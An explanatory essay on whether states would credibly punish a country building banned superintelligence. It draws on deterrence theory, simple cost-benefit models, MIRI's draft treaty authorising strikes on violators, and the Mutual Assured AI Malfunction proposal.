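# Would Rival States Punish a Country That Builds Prohibited AI?

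## What makes a threat of punishment believable

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would ban its most dangerous forms worldwide and punish any country that built them anyway. They would usually forbid developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The proposed punishments range from trade sanctions to sabotage and bombing. *Refining MAIM*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, called for a moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". No such ban was in force in December 2026, so no government has yet had to decide whether to enforce one. Predictions about what governments would do are based on the nuclear record, recent wars and the theory of deterrence.

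Suppose a ban exists, and several intelligence services conclude from satellite images and an informant that a country is training a banned system. The training will finish in four months. The country's government says the building houses its weather service. Other governments have warned for years that they would stop anyone who did this. They can now impose sanctions, sabotage the machines, bomb them, or do little beyond diplomacy. Would they act, and did the country expect them to when it was deciding whether to build?

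A state is a defector if it builds prohibited AI or shelters a developer that does, whether or not it signed the ban. The punishers are the states that threaten or carry out measures against it. If a firm trains a prohibited system inside a state that upholds the ban, the government can send police, cut off the electricity and prosecute the directors. Foreign threats become relevant only if that government protects the firm, which makes the state a defector.

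Threats of bombing are most plausible against a state that has neither nuclear weapons nor a great power to protect it, since such a state can hurt its attackers but cannot destroy them, as a nuclear-armed great power could. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a huge lead in AI would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because AI would not provide a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence. If Fearon is right, anyone who bombs a great power's data centres has to assume that it can still retaliate with nuclear missiles.

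### Capability and will

A threat is credible when its target believes that the threatener can carry it out and would do so if defied. MIRI's essay lists capability and will as two of seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three others concern the red line, the announced or understood act that triggers punishment. The target must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, the punisher must be able to see when it is crossed, and both sides must know where it is. The last two are that the punishment would outweigh the gain and that the target's choices depend on what it stands to gain or lose.

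Outsiders can count a country's bombers much more easily than they can judge its willingness to use them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, considers a world in which threats of sabotage keep countries in check, but it leaves open whether leaders would carry out aggressive retaliation.

Threats also work in two ways. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, for example by threatening to wreck the data centre before training finishes. The American scholar Glenn Snyder defined the idea in 1960, according to the Royal Australian Navy (2025). Deterrence by punishment threatens losses that outweigh the gains even if the act succeeds, such as a decade-long freeze on the country's foreign reserves.

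MIRI's essay notes that strategists often regard credible denial as steadier than punishment and less likely to escalate. Its author doubts that denial is available against AI, because developers can restart from a saved copy and spread the work over many sites, so sabotage would only delay them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that rivals hold back each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It includes "broader hostilities" among the available measures, and at that point denial becomes punishment.

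Nearly any strike on an AI project would be preventive, meaning aimed at a more distant danger, rather than pre-emptive, meaning aimed at an enemy about to attack. Fearon's 1995 argument, as summarised in reading notes on adambrown.info, gives one reason states consider preventive war. A rising power cannot credibly promise to behave well once it is dominant, so a declining rival may prefer to fight early. A country close to superintelligence would be in the rising power's position, because its rivals could not hold it to a promise never to use the system against anyone. But a state that strikes preventively is acting on a forecast, and a government unsure of its forecast has a good reason to wait.

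Waiting may also remove the reason to strike. An attack during training can delay or ruin the system. Once the developer has finished training and hidden copies elsewhere, bombing the training site achieves almost nothing and still risks war. A government can therefore threaten sincerely and later find that carrying out the threat would only make things worse. A defector that foresees this will try to finish training and hide copies quickly.

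### Binding oneself in advance

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to found the modern theory of deterrence, treated this gap between threatening and acting as the central difficulty. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he argued that the United States hardly needs to say it would fight for California, because nobody doubts it. A threat to fight for somewhere else despite great losses is harder to believe. Schelling's remedy was to remove one's own attractive alternatives to carrying out the threat, as a general does by burning the bridge behind his army. The enemy then has to consider what the army will do when it cannot retreat, even if it would have preferred to.

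Schelling's example was West Berlin, where 7,000 American soldiers could not have held off the Soviet army but could have died in a way that Washington could not ignore. In Schelling's view, this made the city one of the most secure outposts of its time. The Western commitment to the whole of Berlin was vaguer, and when the Wall went up, Western governments found they could interpret their obligations as not requiring force. Schelling concluded that an opponent expects a threatener to use any loophole it has left itself.

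The chapter also describes what Schelling called salami tactics, which could be used against an AI ban. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands, then wades, and no single step seems worth punishing. AI research lends itself to this because, as MIRI's essay observes, the help AI gives to AI researchers grows smoothly, which makes it hard to name the day on which ordinary software development became a forbidden project. A ban can set clearer lines by other means, such as keeping foreign inspectors in every large data centre, because a government either expels an inspector or does not.

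The other is the distinction between deterrence and what Schelling called compellence. A state that wants to deter a country from starting something can make its threat and wait indefinitely. To compel a country to stop, it has to move first, set a deadline, and say how much stopping is enough. In the scene above, training has already begun, so the punishers have to compel, which is harder. They must also assure the defector that it will be safe if it complies, because a government that expects to be bombed whether or not it shuts down has no reason to shut down.

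Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, formally models the idea of self-binding and distinguishes two ways of showing that a threat is serious. A leader can tie hands, usually by making a public commitment that voters or colleagues will punish him for abandoning; these penalties are called "audience costs". Or a leader can sink costs by paying in advance for something, such as a mobilisation, that a government with no intention of fighting would not think worth the money. In the model's equilibria, nobody bluffs with either signal, and leaders do better on average by tying hands, although doing so brings a greater risk of war. Fearon concedes that real leaders sometimes bluff, which the model does not explain.

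Later work complicates this distinction. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising both costs money whatever happens and improves the odds in a war, and that bluffing becomes possible again in models that include both effects. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament and found that both kinds of signal raised their estimates of a country's resolve. The size of the increase varied more with a member's general outlook on foreign policy than with military or political experience. The same warning may therefore persuade one government but not its successor.

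States may not bind themselves to punish at all. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) reviewed the Cold War crises and the alliance treaties signed since 1945 and concluded that governments almost always leave themselves a way out. Every one of those treaties is worded flexibly enough for a signatory to stay out of a war without violating the treaty. Governments do not let computers decide whether to go to war, and Reiter denies that the small garrisons were ever meant as tripwires, which contradicts Schelling's reading of Berlin. Governments avoid binding themselves because they fear being dragged into the wrong war, and a war over a data centre whose purpose the intelligence services have only guessed at could well be one. On this evidence, an AI ban might authorise force, as one published draft treaty does, but its members would resist any clause that obliged them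 to use it. They would instead spend money on the relevant forces and intelligence and let other states see that they were doing so.

### Reputation or present interests

If punishers will not bind themselves, a would-be defector has to judge their threats on other grounds, and scholars disagree about which. Daryl Press concluded that leaders in a crisis look at the current balance of power and the interests at stake. The more common view is that a country which failed to act last time will not be believed next time. Press tested that view in *What causes credibility?* (2001), using British and American archives on the Berlin and Cuban crises of 1958 to 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats in those years and then backed down, but its credibility in London and Washington rose because its power was growing. *The Credibility of Power* (2004) describes the same pattern among German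 leaders in the 1930s, who believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it had shifted.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, in War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* (2016), answered that sceptics like Press had looked for evidence in the wrong place. Leaders may judge an opponent's resolve by its past without ever mentioning that past. Saddam Hussein believed Americans would not accept casualties partly because they had left Lebanon after marines were killed there in 1983. Once a crisis has begun, troop movements and diplomacy give leaders newer information, so reputation should matter most earlier, when a leader is deciding whether to start one. Across a broad range of historical disputes, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that countries which gave in were twice as likely to face another challenge. Weak countries presumably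 both give in more and attract more challenges, so part of that difference may reflect weakness rather than reputation. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020), in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, nevertheless saw scholars moving towards agreement that reputation matters under some conditions, but complained that the field still knew little about the psychology of the people who judge it.

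Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's view of reputation suits an AI ban because a government decides to build prohibited AI long before any confrontation, which is when they expect reputation to matter. Yet the punishers would have no record of enforcing such a ban. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo expect leaders to rely more on past cases that closely resemble the present one, and the closest cases are attacks on nuclear programmes. The response to the first discovered violation would set a closer precedent, which gives punishers an extra reason to punish it.

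### When a punisher strikes

A simple rule brings these considerations together. Let V be the harm that the punisher expects from its rival's AI, and d the share of that harm which a strike would avert. Let c be the direct cost of the strike, e the chance that it leads to a major war, and W the cost of that war. The punisher strikes if

d·V > c + e·W

The numbers below are illustrative, in arbitrary units, with d = 0.3, c = 5 and W = 400.

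| Expected harm V | Chance of major war e | Harm averted d·V | Cost c + e·W | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 30 | 9 | Strike |
| 100 | 0.10 | 30 | 45 | Hold back |
| 200 | 0.10 | 60 | 45 | Strike |

When V is 100, the decision changes at a war risk of about 6 per cent. Doubling V raises this threshold to about 14 per cent. No intelligence service can distinguish a 4 per cent chance of war from a 9 per cent chance, so two competent governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same data centre.

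The type of defector mainly affects e and W. Against a state with no nuclear weapons and no protector, both may be low enough for a strike to pass the test easily. Against a nuclear-armed great power, W might be 4,000 instead of 400, and a war risk of just 1 per cent then brings the cost to 45, which rules out the strike when V is 100. V is a belief and can change suddenly. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders will act on what they think AI can do, whatever it can really do. A government may therefore strike because it mistakenly believes its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear forces.

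The two kinds of signal affect the rule differently. Tying hands adds a penalty for backing down, which goes on the left-hand side. In the table's middle row, any penalty above 15 makes the punisher strike instead of holding back. Money already sunk is not in the rule, since it is gone either way, but spending it can help persuade the defector that V is high. In these terms, Press argues that observers work out the inequality from present conditions and pay little attention to the penalty. The rule leaves out sanctions and other lesser measures. It also treats the punisher as a single government, whereas members of a group may each hope that another will do the punishing.

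### When a defector races anyway

The defector has its own sum to do. Let G be its expected gain from building the system, π the chance of a strike, and k the damage that a strike does beyond the setback to the project. Suppose, for simplicity, that a strike removes the same share d of the gain as it does of the harm. With no strike the defector gets G; with a strike it gets (1 − d)G − k. Weighting these outcomes by their chances, it races if

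G(1 − πd) > πk

Suppose, again for illustration, that G = 100, d = 0.3 and k = 20. If a strike is certain, the left side is 70 and the right side is 20. The defector races even though it fully believes the threat, because the gain that survives the strike outweighs the added damage. To deter it, the punishers would have to raise the added damage above 70, which means punishing the country at large, or strike in a way that removes more than 80 per cent of the gain.

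Higher stakes do not deter the defector. If everyone comes to think that the system is twice as powerful, V and G both rise from 100 to 200. The punisher will then strike even at a 10 per cent risk of war, but the defector still races, because racing is worth 140 to it and staying out is worth only 20. A more effective strike makes the punisher more willing to attack and the defector less willing to race. With V and G at 100 and d = 0.9, the punisher averts a loss of 90 by accepting an expected loss of 45. A defector that is sure of being hit stays out, because racing is now worth 10 to it and staying out is still worth 20. Deterrence therefore depends most on how much of a project an attack can destroy, and for how long.

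Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, uses a similar rule for a state considering an attack on a coalition. In this model, retaliation wipes out the whole benefit of attacking, B, and adds a loss, C, so the state attacks whenever the chance of retaliation is below B/(B + C). If B is 100 and C is 20, the coalition has to make retaliation at least 83 per cent likely to deter the attack.

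Voting rules affect that chance. Suppose that each of four members would independently vote to retaliate with probability 0.8 after a real attack and 0.1 after a false alarm. If all four must agree, a real attack brings retaliation 41 per cent of the time, and a false alarm almost never does. If three votes suffice, a real attack brings retaliation 82 per cent of the time, slightly less than is needed, and a false alarm does so 0.4 per cent of the time. If any one member can act for the group, retaliation after a real attack is almost certain, but a false alarm also triggers it about a third of the time. In Aambø's simulations of a four-member coalition, majority voting usually gave the best balance, and leaving the decision to one country did worst. The assumption that members err independently is optimistic, because allies share intelligence, including its mistakes.

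All of this assumes that G is positive. A leader who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, would see G as negative and would not build it even without a threat. Persuading governments of the danger might therefore do more to prevent building than any threat of military force.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, identifies a serious limit to that hope. The paper models two rivals racing to deploy human-level general AI, where a catastrophe strikes both of them whoever causes it. If one rival is certain to deploy, the other faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it deploys or waits, so that loss doesn't affect its choice. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the expected loss is 150. A leader with no rival gets −50 by deploying and zero by staying out, so it stays out. A leader whose rival is certain to deploy gets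 −150 by waiting and −50 by winning the race, so it deploys. Tan calls the conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

The cancellation depends on the chance of disaster being the same whether or not this leader joins the race. If a second racer makes both of them more careless, joining adds to the danger, and fear of disaster again gives him some reason to hold back. Tan also assumes that the race has already begun, and contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose beforehand. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the risk from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. A leader's fear of the technology thus restrains him more when he expects the ban to hold, and that expectation depends partly on whether he thinks his rivals would be punished for breaking it.

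## A draft treaty that authorises attacks on violators

In a 2023 TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for airstrikes on rogue data centres. He demanded a worldwide end to large AI training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and wanted governments to track every specialised AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement began assembling a large cluster of these chips, he argued, the others should fear a war with it less than a breach of the moratorium. He also asked allied nuclear powers to make clear that they would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. A journalist objected in Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his policy might cause. The two disagree about V, the expected harm from a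 rival's AI, which Yudkowsky puts close to the death of everyone.

Two later documents turn the idea into articles and procedures. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The two texts share most of their wording and differ mainly over who governs.

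### What the drafts forbid

Both drafts ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The limit for post-training, the further training of an existing model, is 10²³. Developers may do runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ if they report them first and accept monitoring. These limits cover models far short of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, both released in 2025, took four to five times the permitted maximum. They chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. Accusers would not have to prove a developer's intent, since both drafts treat any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt at superintelligence.

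A second rule requires any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be housed in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed, or four at half speed, to reach 10²⁴ operations. The chip threshold is less well matched to the post-training limit of 10²³ operations, which the same sixteen chips would pass in about ten weeks at full speed outside a monitored facility.

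The limits can also change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, which is why both drafts also ban much AI research. The treaty's chief administrator could tighten the limits immediately for thirty days, after which the governing council would have to approve the change. This keeps the ban up to date but makes it harder for everyone to know where the red line is, and MIRI's own list of conditions for deterrence requires that they know.

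### From suspicion to force

Say the country with the supposed weather service had signed the treaty. The evidence against it would come mainly from other members' intelligence agencies and from whistleblowers, to whom members promise asylum. A member that suspected a violation would notify the country and the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body. The country would then have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

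If the explanation didn't satisfy the accuser, the accuser could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Council called for one, the accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and until then officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The accused country would have a say in choosing the inspectors, and would face at most twenty such visits a year unless the Council raised the limit. If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, require the country to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Article XII uses this term for cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attack.

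On paper, these steps could take less than two weeks, well within the four months the punishing states had in that scene. Sanctions would need longer to hurt. Both drafts make force a last resort, after trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but they waive this order in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A training run with a known end date is nearly always time-sensitive, so the exception could cover most of the cases that matter.

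Under Article XII, any single member may use force without the Council's approval if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence or is about to start. Nobody has to certify the evidence beforehand. The attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical and publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the attack to change the regime. The Council reviews the attack afterwards.

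| | Book's draft treaty | MIRI team's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first, with room for others |
| Ordering a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Finding that a member broke the ban | Majority | Consensus |
| Attack by a single member | No vote needed | No vote needed |
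| Finding that an attack was unjustified | Majority | Consensus |

### What members would be committing to

Article XII is a weak commitment device because it says only that a member "may" act. A reluctant government could always answer that the evidence was not credible or that other measures still had time to work. Unlike Schelling's general, who burned the bridge behind his army, members can still back down. Scher and colleagues spell out the right to use force because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. They may be right, but the article mostly reduces the diplomatic damage from a strike and does little to make the consequences of backing down worse.

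The firmer promises concern bystanders. Members promise to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against outsiders who pursue superintelligence. They also agree not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as aggression or answer them with reprisals or sanctions. If bystanders kept these promises, a strike would be less likely to draw in the target's allies, which would lower e, the chance of a major war.

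The country under attack is much less likely to keep its promise. A non-member never made one, and a member that was hiding a project would deny having one and call the strike unjustified, because the promise covers only attacks that meet the treaty's conditions. Even a guilty government would face public pressure to retaliate after foreign aircraft bombed its territory. An attacker would be unwise to rely on the promise unless it had another reason to expect restraint, such as a target too weak to retaliate.

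The permanent members of the Security Council have guarded their veto at the United Nations since 1945 and are unlikely to accept the book's draft, which gives them seats on the Executive Council but no veto. Eight votes out of fifteen could send inspectors into an American or Chinese laboratory against that government's will. The MIRI team's version is easier for Washington and Beijing to sign because each could block an inspection on its own soil, a finding that it had broken the ban, or a finding that an attack it had carried out was unjustified. But neither could veto the other's decision to use force. If the two disagreed about a suspicious site in China, the agreement would leave the United States free to bomb it based on its own intelligence, and a threat to bomb a nuclear power is the hardest to believe.

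A member may withdraw from the treaty at twelve months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. During that year it must surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and after it leaves, the remaining members may still attack it if it pursues superintelligence. A government that wanted to race would be unlikely to comply, but its refusal to hand over the chips would be public and hard to explain away, which makes it a clearer red line than most in the draft.

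For countries that never join, the MIRI Technical Governance Team propose mostly economic pressure. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips and would ban imports of their AI services, while countries that joined would get access to the members' computing power. The team list sabotage and attack last. They also concede that if one state rushes to build superintelligence and the others are not certain they can stop it, members with their own chips may abandon the agreement and race too. Doubts about enforcement could therefore end the ban before anyone had used Article XII.

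### Self-defence before an attack

Both drafts rest Article XII on Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The book's authors admit that they are not well versed in international law, and most international lawyers would reject this use of Article 51. Some read it as allowing force only after an attack begins. Many others also allow force against an imminent attack. That standard dates back to 1837, when British forces destroyed a ship, the *Caroline*, in American waters. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that the need for self-defence must be instant and overwhelming.

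Few lawyers accept preventive force against a more distant danger. *A More Secure World* (2004), the report of a panel set up by UN secretary-general Kofi Annan, concluded that a government with good evidence of such a danger should take the matter to the Security Council, because allowing one state to act alone would mean allowing every state to do so.

A training run falls outside even the broader reading. It is not an armed attack, and the developers may intend no harm, since the catastrophe the drafters fear would most likely be an accident. The drafters argue that the danger is too great and too fast-moving for states to wait. Some lawyers interpret imminence more loosely for a similar reason. Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that a state could consider whether it would get another chance to act. But he was writing about armed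 groups that were planning violence, and an AI developer may be planning none.

A new treaty could not by itself settle whether such attacks would be legal. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's obligations under the Charter override its obligations under any other agreement. Members might argue that by signing the treaty they had consented to attacks on their own territory, but a country that had not signed would have given no such consent. The Security Council could lawfully authorise a strike, though any permanent member could veto a strike against itself or a friendly country. Legal doubt would probably not stop a government that expected human extinction, but its allies might still refuse it the use of their bases and airspace, which would make the strike harder to carry out.

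### If only some leaders are convinced

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, argues that few states would probably need punishing, because leaders who understood the danger would fear for their own lives and so would want the treaty and help to enforce it. The page grants that a state might gamble if its leaders saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. At those odds, the gamble looks worthwhile to anyone who thinks extinction is less than 19 times as bad as the wealth and power are good.

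Scher and colleagues consider such odds badly mistaken, but many researchers' estimates are closer to those odds than to the paper's near-certainty of disaster. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. The rest put the chance lower. Leaders who consult experts will hear both views, and some will choose the one that supports building.

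The case for the treaty relies on the threat of attack to deter a leader who is unconvinced of the danger. If the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all believed that their survival was at stake, and said so plainly, he would probably not want to test them. This is plausible, but it assumes that the leaders of the two countries best able to build superintelligence are already convinced. A leader who thinks the warnings are nonsense may also suspect that foreign leaders privately agree with him and only want to protect their own lead. They could weaken that suspicion by shutting down their own large training runs and admitting foreign inspectors. Fearon would call this sinking costs, and it would add more to the threat's credibility than the wording of Article XII.

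Disagreement about the danger among the states that would do the punishing is harder to resolve. A government that sees little danger will not risk a war over another country's data centre, and under the MIRI team's consensus rule, one such government on the Council could block every inspection. Governments that are convinced of the danger could still act without the others, but only if they were strong enough.

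The authors also point to North Korea, which defied international law to build nuclear weapons but has never used them, as a sign that even such governments avoid self-destruction. The example is less reassuring for an AI ban, because the authors think building superintelligence is itself the danger, and severe sanctions did not stop North Korea from building its weapons.

### How near a ban is

The United States and China, the two governments that such a treaty would need most, have so far agreed only to talk. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they arranged a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*).

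The terms that the American and Chinese governments announced for these talks include no limit on training, no inspections and no penalties. The American name for the talks makes them sound closer to a ban than they are. Berkowitz (2026) reported that name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains, and the Chinese government calls the same forum the "AI Dialogue".

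According to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US and China had launched their AI dialogue (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the November talks as due. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

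An incident channel would fit the first stage of the MIRI team's plan, which starts with transparency and confidence-building and moves to inspections and enforcement later. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said that political will was the most obvious thing missing. He also warned that delay would make a ban harder to check, because chips would spread and AI systems might take over research now done by a fairly small number of people, whom inspectors could interview.

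Some campaigners have instead proposed national bans, such as a ban on new data centres in the United States. Leahy and Alfour reject that ban in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the campaign group ControlAI. They argue that American companies would carry on in their existing buildings or move abroad, while China kept building. They would welcome a national ban on superintelligence, but they also want an international agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, so that none has to stop first. They claim a right of self-defence against countries that pursue superintelligence. Until enough countries join, however, a government that wanted to threaten a country building superintelligence would have to do so without a treaty.

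## Mutual sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect great powers to make such threats whether or not a treaty exists. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their March 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, describes the resulting standoff, in which fear of sabotage holds each power back. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

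The paper presents MAIM as both a forecast and a policy. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the two (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). States might sabotage each other's projects even if nobody recommended it, and whether they should is a separate question.

### The forecast and the policy

In the forecast, a state with AI systems better than any human scientist could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, perhaps including some that neutralise nuclear arsenals. Its rivals could not rely on its promises of restraint, and they would also suffer if it lost control of the system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that the rivals' survival is at risk either way, so they would try to disable the project before its completion.

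Replying to the paper's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that governments could begin without a new doctrine. Spy agencies already watch rivals' technology, and military hackers already prepare to disrupt it. The targets are also vulnerable. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

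The measures form an escalation ladder. A state can begin by spying on its rival's project. It can then damage the project secretly, attack it openly through computer networks, or strike the data centres with conventional weapons. The most extreme measure is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival repeated chances to back down. It also suits an attacker that does not know whether the milder measures will work.

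As a policy, MAIM means keeping AI projects open to sabotage while making the sabotage predictable. Governments would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate and agree on the consequences. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people and was less likely to start a war. They would accept inspections, so that nobody had to act on a rumour. They would also leave their most valuable computers unfortified because, as Delaney explains, a rival government has less need to bomb a project that its hackers can watch and disrupt. The simplest versions require no treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja intend the arrangement to last only some years, until states can verify each other's conduct more reliably.

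### A red line around automated research

Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing AI research without human involvement. The paper calls this an intelligence recursion, because each generation of AI would build the next. Hendrycks expects it to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it.

In MIRI's essay, David Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence and considers the red line its main weakness. One condition is that a state cannot reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line. A red line at automated research may meet this condition, since Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion is the most plausible route to dominance. But that line is very close to the goal. Abecassis warns that a state could quickly redirect AI that writes software on its own to build a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal, leaving its rivals almost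 no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Nobody has yet observed a recursion, so their answer depends on the accuracy of those projections.

MAIM has more trouble meeting the condition that rivals can monitor the line. Developers themselves cannot predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding flaws in software, and a model can gain abilities long after its main training. A foreign spy agency has to judge the same things with less access. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang underestimate this problem. They hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to admit inspectors. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspectors to know when to carry out its threat and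 needs a believable threat to get the inspectors in. The state could avoid this by threatening things it can already see, such as ordinary data centres, but Abecassis knows of no precedent for blackmail of that kind.

A state must also be able to explain where its line is. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast AI development with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a good answer to the claim that a red line must be exact, but it does not solve the monitoring problem. Everyone would know if the grid had gone down, but a rival may not know whether another state has done forbidden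 automated research.

The line blurred further in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Research progress did not necessarily increase eightfold, because writing code is only part of research. Anthropic's AI agents could run code and hand hours of work to other agents, but the company said that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without human help.

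In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab had released four versions of its Gemini 4 model in about five weeks. Faisal explains in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) that AI had helped researchers design, tune and debug new systems. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran on its own, and he said humans would continue to oversee it.

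Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for AI that builds its successor without human help, whereas Kavukcuoglu used it for the help that AI already gives. Hendrycks and Khoja exclude such help from their red line, so on this evidence neither company has crossed it. But the difference between these companies and a prohibited project is how much humans still contribute, which a foreign government cannot easily measure. A company could also keep a few people to approve decisions they no longer understood, and truthfully say that its research was not fully automated.

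Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, much as the draft treaties do. Rivals could then see a violation more easily and would have more time to respond. But this line would also delay some of AI's benefits, so governments that want those benefits would be slower to accept it.

### Whether a rival could strike, and would dare to

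Abecassis bases his doubts about the punisher's capability partly on Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Even that attack probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued more slowly. He admits that the games are a small sample.

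Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI work still depends on very large data centres, and that protecting them would take time that a developer could not spare in a race. That is persuasive while the race is close, but a developer with a comfortable lead could accept the delay, and rivals would most want to stop that developer.

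Doubts about whether states would be willing to sabotage a rival are harder to answer. Wildeford and Delaney observe that a target can deter its saboteurs. The 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage. One defender of MAIM conceded in a comment on the essay that this strategy was plausible, though destabilising.

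Another obstacle is that governments treat training an AI model as legitimate business and would treat a missile attack on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger, and they note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments accepted MAD after seeing what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas they may have to decide whether to attack a superintelligence project before anyone has seen what superintelligence can do.

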